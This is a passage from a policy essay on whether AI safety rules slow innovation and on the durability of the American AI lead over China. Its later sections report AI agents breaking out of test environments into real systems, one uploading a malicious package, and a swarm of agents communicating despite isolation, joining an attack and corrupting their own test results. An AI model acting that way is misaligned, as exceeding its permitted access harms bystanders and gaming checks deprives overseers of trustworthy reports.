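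Investment data offers a better comparison, because economists can compare European start-ups with American ones. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) does this for venture capital, the money that investors put into young companies in exchange for a share of them. According to a release on PR Newswire, it estimated 26.1% fewer monthly deals in the EU and 33.8% less money per deal. Data Catalyst, which promoted these results, had also supported Wagman's research. A later version in the journal Marketing Science, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, reports the strongest effects for newer companies, companies that rely on data and companies that sell to consumers. The effect was much smaller between 2016, when the EU passed the law, and 2018, when it began to apply.

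These figures measure how far Europe fell behind other places, so they may overstate the absolute loss. If an investor moves one deal from Berlin to Boston, Europe loses one and America gains one, and the gap grows by two. A government that seeks dominance, however, cares about the gap. A follow-up paper, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025), found that American investors retreated from European start-ups after May 2018. Some reduced the effect by investing jointly with a European partner who knew the local rules. The data end in 2019, so they don't show whether the investors came back once they understood the law.

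The effects were milder among established companies. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reviews studies in which technology companies' profits fell by 2.1% and companies stored 26% less data. Because data is a small share of most companies' spending, their production costs rose by only 0.1% to 0.6%. According to the review, the most reliable finding is that the law burdened small companies and helped large ones by leaving them with fewer competitors.

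The analogy with data law works best for the AI Act's high-risk rules, which also apply to thousands of companies of every size, and poorly for frontier rules such as SB 53, which don't apply to start-ups. A data law may also affect AI developers more than it affected the average company, since they train their models on data.

### Size thresholds, and rules that pay for themselves

Legislators often protect small companies by exempting them from rules, but exemptions can discourage growth. Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen studied this in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), using data from France, where many labour rules begin at 50 employees. They found that companies just below the threshold were less likely to innovate than slightly smaller ones. These companies also responded to rising demand for their products with less innovation than other companies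 did, presumably because a successful invention would have pushed them past 50 employees and into the costlier rules.

Researchers fitted an economic model to the data and estimated that the rules reduced innovation across the French economy by about 5.4%. The loss was all in minor improvements. Companies near the threshold had little reason to pursue an invention that would bring modest growth and subject them to the extra rules, but a breakthrough was still worth it.

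SB 53 has a similar threshold at $500 million in revenue. If the RAISE estimate is roughly right, crossing it would cost a company about 0.06% of its revenue, which is little reason to stop growing. A company might have more reason to keep its training just below 10^26 operations, but that would also limit its model's capabilities, so a company trying to lead the world is unlikely to do it. The French result is stronger evidence against attaching expensive duties, such as yearly audits or a licence, to a low threshold.

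In *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship* (1995), Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued that well-designed environmental rules push companies to find improvements they had overlooked, and that the savings can partly or fully offset the cost of complying. In one of their examples, Dutch flower growers were under pressure to stop polluting soil and groundwater, so they moved their flowers into greenhouses and grew them in recirculated water and rock wool. This reduced fertiliser and pesticide use and improved the flowers. In the same journal issue, the economists Karen Palmer, Wallace Oates and Paul Portney asked why companies would need a law to make them look for such improvements if they were profitable.

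Managers do sometimes overlook profitable changes, and a rule can also assure them that their competitors will bear the same costs. But few economists think this is typical. Abiri writes that a meta-analysis by Mark Cohen and Adeline Tubb confirms that environmental rules consistently drive innovation. According to his own footnote, however, their finding is about productivity, which can change for many other reasons. His other main example is Tesla, which grew while California required carmakers to sell zero-emission vehicles. That rule created demand for Tesla's product, whereas a duty to test frontier models creates demand for testing companies, which is helpful but doesn't speed up the development of the models.

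Something like the Porter effect is plausible in AI when customers are paying partly for safety. A hospital, for example, doesn't want an agent that breaks into its suppliers' computers. If a testing rule had made the hypothetical Corvane find that fault before launch, the company would have had a better product to sell. Disclosure rules have a weaker effect because they improve the product only if somebody reads the reports and responds to them.

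### When liability helps research and when it stops it

Suppose Corvane earns $100 million a year from an agent, before paying any claims, and expects to pay $20 million to injured people. If $5 million of safety research would halve the claims, the research would save Corvane $5 million overall. If Corvane expected $300 million in claims, the same research would still leave it paying $150 million, more than the agent earns, so it would withdraw the agent.

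W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found this pattern in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), which measured American manufacturers' liability by their insurance costs. At low and moderate levels, companies facing more liability spent more on research and introduced more new products, but at very high levels the relationship reversed. For the average company in the sample, liability raised research spending relative to sales by about 15%. The effect was stronger for research on products than for research on manufacturing methods, as one would expect if companies were trying to design safer goods.

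The data come from the 1980s and can't fully separate the effect of liability from other differences between industries. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, offers a cleaner test. In the 1980s a small company, Vitek, made jaw implants with Teflon, a material sold by DuPont. The implants broke down inside patients, Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and the patients sued DuPont instead. DuPont won nearly all the cases, but only after years of legal bills. DuPont and other large suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants because the sales were too small to justify the risk. Galasso and Luo found that patents for implants fell by about a third relative to patents for other medical devices. In 1998 Congress protected suppliers from such lawsuits if they had only provided the material.

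Heavy liability is sometimes justified. If an agent does $300 million of harm a year and brings much less benefit, it should leave the market, and losing that innovation does not hurt the public. The implants were different because many patients needed them and DuPont had not designed the faulty ones. Liability did the most damage where it fell on a supplier that earned almost nothing from the product and had little control over its design.

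An AI developer can resemble DuPont when it sells a general model cheaply and a customer builds a medical product on it. The developer might refuse to serve hospitals if it faced unlimited claims. A developer that gives its model away earns even less from each use. But frontier companies have far more control over how their models behave than DuPont had over a jaw implant, and they can't abandon AI models without abandoning their business. If a court divided the damages between Corvane and the hospital group according to what each could have prevented, it would preserve most of the incentive to do safety research, with less risk of driving Corvane out of health care.

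Liability also affects start-ups differently from large companies. A large company can insure itself or pay a settlement out of revenue, but a single verdict may bankrupt a start-up. That risk could scare off investors. It could also make the start-up reckless, because bankruptcy caps its owners' losses.

### Is regulation the reason Europe is behind?

Vance and other advocates of dominance often point to Europe as proof that rules stifle technology. Anu Bradford disputes this in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), on which Abiri relies. She accepts that digital rules cost money, especially for smaller companies, but argues that other problems do far more to explain why Europe has so few technology giants:

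- Its capital markets are small and divided by country, so growing companies struggle to raise large sums.
- Its bankruptcy laws punish failed founders harshly, which discourages people from taking risks.
- Its immigration rules make it harder to attract foreign talent.
- Its labour laws make it difficult for a company to change direction quickly.

The timing supports her. Google, Amazon and Facebook had all grown enormous before the GDPR took effect, and the AI Act came later still. But Europe has had common data protection rules since 1995, before Google existed, though companies took the old rules much less seriously because the fines were small.

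A more awkward objection to Bradford's argument is that bankruptcy, immigration and labour laws are regulation too. Her argument clears Europe's digital rules of most of the blame, but it doesn't rebut the view that Europe regulates too much in general. The French study of size thresholds concerned labour law, so it is equally consistent with both positions. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) cites a report that blames accumulated rules for raising costs and keeping new companies out of markets. On that view, a company may be able to cope with each law but not with all of them together, and a study of any single law would miss most of the problem.

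The causes she cites may also interact with the rules she defends. Europe's shortage of capital makes its start-ups depend on American investors, and Jia and colleagues found that these investors pulled back after the GDPR. A law that would be a minor problem in California could therefore do more damage where capital is already scarce.

For frontier AI, the sums involved still support Bradford's argument. The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) estimates that its whole simplification package, which covers data and other digital rules as well as AI, could save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. Anthropic spends roughly that much on computing every two months. The Commission's estimate leaves out companies that were never founded because of the rules, and the GDPR studies suggest that these may be the larger loss. But a European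 company would need to raise tens of billions of euros to compete with Anthropic even if the EU repealed the AI Act.

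## Does a technological lead last, and does it bring security?

Even when a safety rule delays a company by months, a government gains from scrapping it only if the lead lasts and makes the country safer, which are Abiri's other two premises. On most measures, American developers have stayed ahead of Chinese ones since 2023, although any single model's advantage has usually lasted less than a year. In 2026, the American lead gave governments an early warning about weaknesses in the internet's cryptography. Leading American models also broke into computers that their developers did not intend them to reach.

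### How far ahead is the United States?

The most quoted figures come from the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, by Nestor Maslej and colleagues at Stanford University. The best American model scored 9.3% higher than the best Chinese one in January 2024, but only 1.7% higher in February 2025. The scores come from Arena, a website where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. Abiri bases much of his argument that leads don't last on this narrowing gap.

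The next edition, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), gives a gap of 0.4%, or 5 points, for the same February, perhaps because it uses scores that Arena adjusted for answer style. By March 2026 the gap had grown to 2.7%, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scoring 1,503 points and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview scoring 1,464. On this measure, the American lead widened over the year, although many people thought it was vanishing.

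The percentages are a poor guide to either change because Arena's scale, like that of chess ratings, has no true zero. If the website added 1,000 points to every score, the 2.7% would shrink to 1.6% although no model had changed. The gap in points is more meaningful. On a chess-style scale, a lead of 39 points implies that voters with a preference choose the American model about 56% of the time, down from about 64% in January 2024, when the gap was roughly 100 points. Both figures measure voters' preferences, so a defence ministry could not use them to judge whether a model could break into a power station.

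Other rankings showed the gap between US and Chinese AI narrowing instead. Bloomberg Intelligence, an investment research group, found an average gap of 10% to 15% over a year, then 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), a report in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at about 3% in October.

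The American lead is easier to interpret when measured in months. Researchers check when an American model first matched the best Chinese model. Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

CAISI (2026) reached a similar result for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, using a method from school exams. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The model solves the task with this probability:

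**1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − δ)))**

CAISI estimated each model's ability from tests in five fields, using a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If DeepSeek V4 had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time. DeepSeek V4 scored about the same as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

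On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, the lag was only about two months. In three mathematics contests, DeepSeek V4 came within three percentage points of GPT-5.5. On a programming test that CAISI had never published, DeepSeek V4 scored 44% against GPT-5.5's 78%, and on hacking challenges it scored an estimated 32% against 71%. Developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, so the longer lag is more believable. CAISI is part of a government that wants to lead, but it committed to its set of tests before seeing the results.

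In July 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, seemed to close the gap with the United States. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat both Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's tests of front-end coding, the programming of what users see on a website. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote a report called "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

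A week after Kimi K3's launch, British and American government testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. The testers also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The most serious outcome was running code of the model's own choosing on the target, which the best American models did in 20 cases on average and K3 never did. But K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten tries, so it could probably attack a small, badly defended company.

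Britain's AI Security Institute had already measured how far open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, lag behind closed ones at hacking. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the two best open-weight models, both Chinese, performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. In October, DeepSeek's researchers privately estimated their lag at three to six months, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026).

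| Measure | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index | Since 2023 | 7 months on average |
| CAISI, five fields | April 2026 | 8 months |
| Tests DeepSeek chose | April 2026 | 2 months |
| AISI, hacking by open models | January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, hacking by open models | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| DeepSeek researchers' private estimate | October 2026 | 3 to 6 months |

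Even a lead measured in months is less exact than it looks. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been four months, or 8 index points, behind the best closed ones. But it also estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace gaining 8 points would take almost seven months. Progress comes in jumps, so a model can match one from four months ago and still be far behind one that has just come out.

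A lag of four to eight months fits most of this evidence, though the lag is shorter in chat and web design. Abiri is right that a single model's advantage disappears quickly, but a country can keep its lead if its companies replace each model before rivals match it, as American companies have mostly done for more than three years. The short lag is evidence against the hope that speeding up once by dropping safety tests would put the United States too far ahead to catch.

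### How do rivals catch up?

Chinese developers do a great deal of original research, so they would make progress even if they never saw an American model. They also have cheaper ways to catch up.

One way to catch up with a technological leader is to build on open models, as developers abroad did after Meta's LLaMA leaked. The strongest open models now come mainly from Chinese companies, so American start-ups can build on Chinese work. Criminals anywhere can also use these models.

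Another is distillation, in which a developer puts questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to imitate the useful answers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents and found the practice spreading from universities into industry, as AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports. In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model. They warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs.

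Distillation is legal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competing models. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation campaigns involving Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one of several factors, along with better engineering, algorithms and data. Both sides have an interest in the explanation they give, and nobody has published a measurement that would show which is right.

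The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* argues that K3's uneven results lend support to the distillation accusations. American companies let the public use their models for writing and programming but block many requests for help with hacking, so a distiller can't collect the blocked answers. If this explains K3's weakness at hacking, safeguards against misuse also help preserve the American lead.

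Researchers who change jobs also take knowledge with them, but this may matter less for China than one would expect. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution found in 2025 that more than half of the researchers behind DeepSeek's papers had never left China to study or work.

Theft could quickly erase a lead, because a model's weights fit on a few hard drives. In 2024 US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems while secretly working with Chinese companies. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the largest models to guard against theft. A country that imposes such a duty for safety reasons also protects its lead.

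Followers also benefit from gains in efficiency. Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that pace, a company with a quarter of the leader's computing power could match the leader's current model in 16 months without copying anything. Running models has also become cheaper. One attempt at the British institute's simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far.

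### What slows them down?

Computing power is the main obstacle for Chinese developers. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, yet the gap between American and Chinese models on Arena shrank over the next two years. Critics can reasonably call the controls a failure, but supporters can answer that Chinese companies were renting the same chips in other countries.

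On November 19, 2026, a new Commerce Department rule restricted that route. Chinese companies now need a licence for access to large computing clusters abroad, with a threshold of roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At the same time, OpenAI and Anthropic were getting better at blocking distillation. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with the companies' plans:

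- Z.ai missed its November target for its next flagship model, partly because of the blocks on distillation. The chip rule could push the launch into 2027.
- Moonshot expects the interval between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad.

DeepSeek's researchers thought their lag could grow to nine months if they could no longer distil American models at all. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* is even more pessimistic about Chinese companies' prospects.

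These forecasts come mostly from anonymous sources, a few weeks into a new policy. Z.ai has already released a smaller model, and says a new design lets the model match others about three or four times its size. Scarcity gives engineers a strong reason to find such savings. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American champions with a "rotating cast of dozens" in China. A measure that delays Z.ai may therefore leave another Chinese company nearly on schedule. If the controls leave a hostile rival only slightly behind, the race models suggest the rival may take more risks.

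Secrecy can also prolong a lead. Almost every public comparison uses released models, but developers keep some of their best work to themselves for months. *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, a 2026 forum post, puts Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 less than two months behind Anthropic's Opus 4.6 by release date. Its estimate rises to about six months after allowing for Mythos, which Anthropic was already using internally in February. Keeping a model internal stops rivals from querying and distilling it, but it also stops the public from evaluating it and the developer from selling it.

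The strongest reason to expect a more durable lead is that AI may speed up AI research. Suppose a leading company is six months ahead when its models become good enough to double the pace of its work. Over the next six months, it makes as much progress as it used to make in a year. Its rival then reaches the same point and speeds up too. The leader is still six months ahead, but the difference in capability is now twice as large. If the rival lacks the computing power to speed up, the leader's advantage in months grows too.

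*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that the work AI coding agents do for AI developers may already show the early stages of this process. It also cites sceptics who think procurement and production would still slow the use of new ideas, and others who expect spies to make any advantage short-lived.

### Leading at what?

Test scores measure only one kind of lead. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that Chinese developers are racing along "other axes of progress", partly because of their constraints and partly because of what Beijing wants. For example, Beijing wants to spread AI through industry, and government documents encourage distillation because small, cheap models are easier to install in factories.

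USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, links China's open-model strategy to its industrial dominance. The connection is plausible. A manufacturer can download an open model, adapt it to its own machines and run it without paying an American company for each request. If thousands of factories do this while Americans mostly use AI for office tasks such as writing emails, China could gain more economic and military strength from AI than the United States, even if American models lead on every benchmark.

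Safety rules for frontier models would have little influence on this contest, which depends more on engineers, electricity and factory owners' willingness to change how they work.

### What did the lead buy in 2026?

The best evidence that a lead brings security is the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on December 5, 2026. In it, the companies disclosed that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They told the US government before the public, and have withheld their methods and the names of the affected algorithms.

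The companies see no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to switch to those standards in the first half of 2027. Three days before the announcement, the National Security Agency had urged the most sensitive American networks to speed up the same change. After a briefing from the United States, Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

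If a Chinese company had made the discovery first, Beijing might have kept it secret and used it to read other countries' messages. Advocates of dominance can fairly say they have been warning about this.

The head start may still end before the repairs are finished. If Chinese developers are four to eight months behind, they could find the same weaknesses between April and August 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI should have finished switching to the newer standards by about then, but many hospitals, banks and ministries will not have. An earlier American plan gave government agencies until 2035 to switch. Spies may also have stored encrypted messages that they could read later. And since two companies found weaknesses independently, a third may soon do the same.

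The lead was useful because the companies were cautious with it. They tested the models before releasing them, reported what they found and withheld the details. If they had rushed the models to market, customers could have discovered the weaknesses too, and defenders would have had little or no head start. Britain's AI Security Institute also describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders.

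Other countries may find the episode less reassuring. The US government learned of the weaknesses first and could use them for spying before anyone else fixes them. Britain got a briefing because it is an ally.

### When the leader's own models cause harm

Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during hacking tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had given the models internet access. One model, Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide their actions.

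OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) later reported hacks by Meta's and Google's models. These developers are among the companies that the United States relies on for its lead.

The incidents are weaker evidence against racing than they first appear, because nobody has shown that competition caused these mistakes, and an unhurried company can also configure a test badly. A developer that skipped such tests would have avoided these break-ins but would have learned less about its models before selling them. The incidents do show that the abilities a country wants for its defence can harm bystanders when a model misjudges its situation. A larger lead over China would not have protected the companies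 whose systems the models entered.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung argue that a country trying to reach AGI first might be overtaken, start a war, or lose control of the AI it builds.

The danger of being overtaken is simple. At most one country can win, and the United States has no guarantee of being the one. The danger of war has several causes:

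- Satellites can count missiles, but nobody can count AI capability, so both sides may believe they would win.
- One side may enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers have already compromised its systems.
- Faster weapons leave leaders less time to think, and a country that is losing ground may be tempted to let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons.
- A government may fear that its rival's AI will soon be able to find its submarines and mobile missile launchers, and so feel pressure to strike before it loses its deterrent.

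Rendall and his co-authors acknowledge disagreement about the last of these. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. Rendall and his co-authors reply that even a mistaken fear can make a government quick to fire in a crisis. They also accept that AGI might help keep the peace, for example by monitoring arms control agreements.

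A lead of a few months could be especially awkward, because it may frighten the rival without lasting long enough to protect the leader. The cryptography disclosure, for example, gives Chinese generals reason to wonder which of their messages American agencies can read. No public evidence yet shows how Beijing has reacted.

Loss of control is different because it does not matter which country is ahead. If an American AI far more capable than people escaped human control, Americans would gain nothing from having built it before China did. The argument about war applies even if superintelligence is distant or impossible, because it only requires a government to fear that its rival is close to a decisive advantage.

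### How much testing would use up a lead?

Suppose the hypothetical Corvane is L months ahead of its closest Chinese rival, and a new rule makes it test each model for d extra months before release. Let k be the share of the rival's progress that depends on copying released models. The rival has to wait for that share too, so Corvane's lead becomes roughly:

**L − (1 − k) × d**

With a lead of seven months, the average that Epoch AI found, the results are:

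| Delay from testing | Lead if the rival copies nothing (k = 0) | Lead if half its progress is copying (k = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6 months | 6.5 months |
| 3 months | 4 months | 5.5 months |
| 7 months | None | 3.5 months |
| 12 months | Rival leads by 5 months | 1 month |

The June order's review lasts at most 30 days, so making it mandatory would use up about a seventh of this lead, or a quarter if the lead were only four months. A year-long licensing process would let a rival that worked independently take the lead. Nobody has measured k, and the dispute over distillation is largely about how big it is.

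The table assumes that Corvane's engineers work on the next model while testers examine the current one, so every model is late by the same amount and the delays do not accumulate. If each month of testing instead stopped development for a month, and Corvane normally finished a new model every six months, an independent rival would catch up after seven models, or about four years. A regulator could therefore do more damage by tying up a company's researchers and computers than by postponing its launches.

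Whether the lost months matter depends on what the lead is for. For a company selling a model, even a short delay can be expensive. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and Kimi K3 beat it at front-end coding 37 days later. The government's export order kept Fable 5 off the market for 18 of those days.

Postponing a public launch harms defence much less. Defenders can use a model while testers are still examining it, as Anthropic's partners did with Mythos. The companies that found the cryptographic weaknesses warned the government without releasing anything. A later launch may even help defenders, because criminals and foreign developers also have to wait.

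Testing would slow a company most if it had to be finished before the company could use a model in its own research. If the model would double the pace of that research, the company would lose a month's worth of progress at the old pace for each month it waited, and a rival without such a rule could pull ahead. But an untested model would also be most dangerous when used this way, because it would be helping to build its successor.

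## Do companies use the race argument to avoid accountability?

A company that would have to test its models before selling them has an obvious reason to argue that testing helps China. In early 2025, the Trump administration invited suggestions for its AI Action Plan, and the leading developers submitted theirs in writing. Eighteen months later, the heads of several of the same companies called for AI development to slow down, and Trump refused, citing the race with China.

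### What three companies asked for in March 2025

OpenAI (2025) emphasized competition with China the most. It said the Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and asked the federal government to relieve companies of state AI bills, which it counted at 781 that year. Under its proposal, companies could instead work with the Commerce Department on a "purely voluntary and optional basis", and those that did would receive liability protections, including exemption from state rules on the security of frontier models. As an example of such a rule, OpenAI cited SB 1047, which California's governor had vetoed in 2024 and which was stricter than its successor, SB 53. Fortune (2025) pointed out that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had often asked for regulation in earlier years.

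Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) contains several of the same requests but mentions China only when discussing patents. Google wrote more generally of a "global AI competition" and complained that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks".

Anthropic (2025) also said it wanted American dominance, but it cited China as a reason for more testing. It found that DeepSeek's R1 model answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the person asking clearly meant harm. Anthropic concluded that the government needed to be able to test any powerful model quickly, foreign or American.

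| | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Override state AI laws | Override state laws on frontier models | No request |
| Testing | Voluntary | Voluntary, with other countries accepting the home government's tests | More government testing, compulsory if evidence shows critical security risks |
| Liability | Protection for companies that join the voluntary scheme | Developers not responsible for misuse by customers or users | No request |
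| Export controls | Strict for China, looser for more friendly countries | "Balanced", with less burden on American cloud companies | Tighter, covering more chips and smaller orders |

Just Security found that preemption was a common theme across the submissions it compared. Meyer (2025) reports in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* that Meta did not publicise its proposals.

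Google's and OpenAI's liability requests would have affected the hypothetical Corvane differently. Google wanted each company to answer for the steps it controls. Under that approach, Corvane could still be liable to the sixty patients because it trained the agent and released it despite its engineer's warning. The hospital group would answer for leaving the agent unsupervised. OpenAI's proposal would have freed Corvane from state security rules if it joined the voluntary scheme. OpenAI did not explain whether "liability protections" would also block the patients' lawsuit.

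On export controls, each company's view of how to beat China matched its commercial interests. Google rents out computing power around the world, and OpenAI wanted to reach as many foreign customers as possible. Anthropic sold no chips, so tighter controls would cost it little and would hold back its Chinese competitors. According to the AI Now Institute, chip restrictions have left Nvidia and Oracle "deeply unhappy" by closing off a huge market.

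OpenAI's main argument against state laws was that officials can enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. That is probably true, but it is just as true of federal laws, so the argument counts against any binding American rule. OpenAI also did not mention the tests, filings and security assessments that the Chinese government already required of Chinese chatbots.

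Opponents have used the same argument against laws that had little to do with frontier models. AI Now traces it to the mid-2010s and lists three targets in Congress: a data protection law, a 2022 package of antitrust reforms, and a bill on AI accountability. A privacy law might slow some AI research, but antitrust reform seems unlikely to give China the lead. However, AI Now is a committed critic of these companies, and its list does not show that the argument defeated the bills.

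It is also unclear how much the 2025 submissions influenced policy. Trump later tried to override state laws and left testing voluntary, as OpenAI and Google had asked. But in January 2025, two months before the companies wrote to him, he had ordered officials to remove barriers to American dominance.

### Money in the 2026 elections

AI companies' executives and investors also spent heavily to influence who would write the rules. They mostly used super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) examined the filings of two rival networks.

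OpenAI's president and investors in the company funded Leading the Future, which started in August 2025. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group aims to block state AI rules and punish the legislators who promote them. Public First, which supports tighter regulation, was set up to counter Leading the Future. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit, on the condition that it did not spend the money on elections.

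The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act. He lost a congressional primary in June, which might discourage other legislators from writing AI bills. But because both sides spent money on the race, we can't tell from the result how much the spending against him mattered.

The networks then became more cautious as voters grew angry about data centres and jobs. Sledge calculated that only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general election races. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises his analysis, adds that Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by October 26 and still had $34 million. The super PAC had also passed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, and a watchdog group alleges that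 this broke federal disclosure rules.

These sums are small for the industry. Anthropic alone was worth $965 billion in June, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). The spending shows that AI companies and their backers care about regulation and disagree about it, but it offers little evidence about whether any of them believe what they say about China.

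### The companies that asked to slow down

Leaders and staff at AI companies have asked for more oversight, which would be unlikely if the companies used the race argument only to escape it. *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (Axios, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Amodei argued for compulsory testing and auditing of frontier models, as with cars and medicines, and said the government should block unsafe ones. In July, more than 1,200 workers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta asked Washington to help build a slowdown plan (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who believed that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "at maximum speed for much longer".

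On September 12, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for the whole industry to slow down. Earlier that year, he had dismissed a substantial slowdown as untenable because authoritarian countries would carry on. He gave two reasons for wanting one now. First, AI had become much better at building its own successors since about the summer, and this might outrun people's ability to control it. Second, OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face.

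*Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (Franzen, 2026) describes an investigation of that attack by METR, which evaluates AI models. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Some damaged their own test results to help the group. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

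He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access, similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with their governments' help.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators. As Franzen notes, this did not mean pausing development or slowing the company's own training.

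Within hours, Altman agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and promised similar evaluators at OpenAI. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) presented the two men's statements as a joint change of direction. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also showed support, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026).

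Trump refused, telling reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins" and that he wanted to keep the United States ahead of China. He called the executives' concerns "a hoax" during a live phone call with Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, who also thinks the risks are exaggerated. A slowdown would make Nvidia's chips less urgent to buy, so Huang's opposition is as convenient for him as the other executives' views are for them. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted Trump's position even with Xi Jinping's.

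### Were they protecting themselves?

David Sacks, Trump's former AI chief, accused Amodei of seeking regulatory capture, which means shaping rules to protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. He thought the rules would lock in the leaders' advantage over newcomers. He also argued that AI companies feared "massive product-liability exposure" if their models enabled a damaging cyberattack. He wrote that if the companies thought their models were too dangerous, they could slow down without "anyone else's permission".

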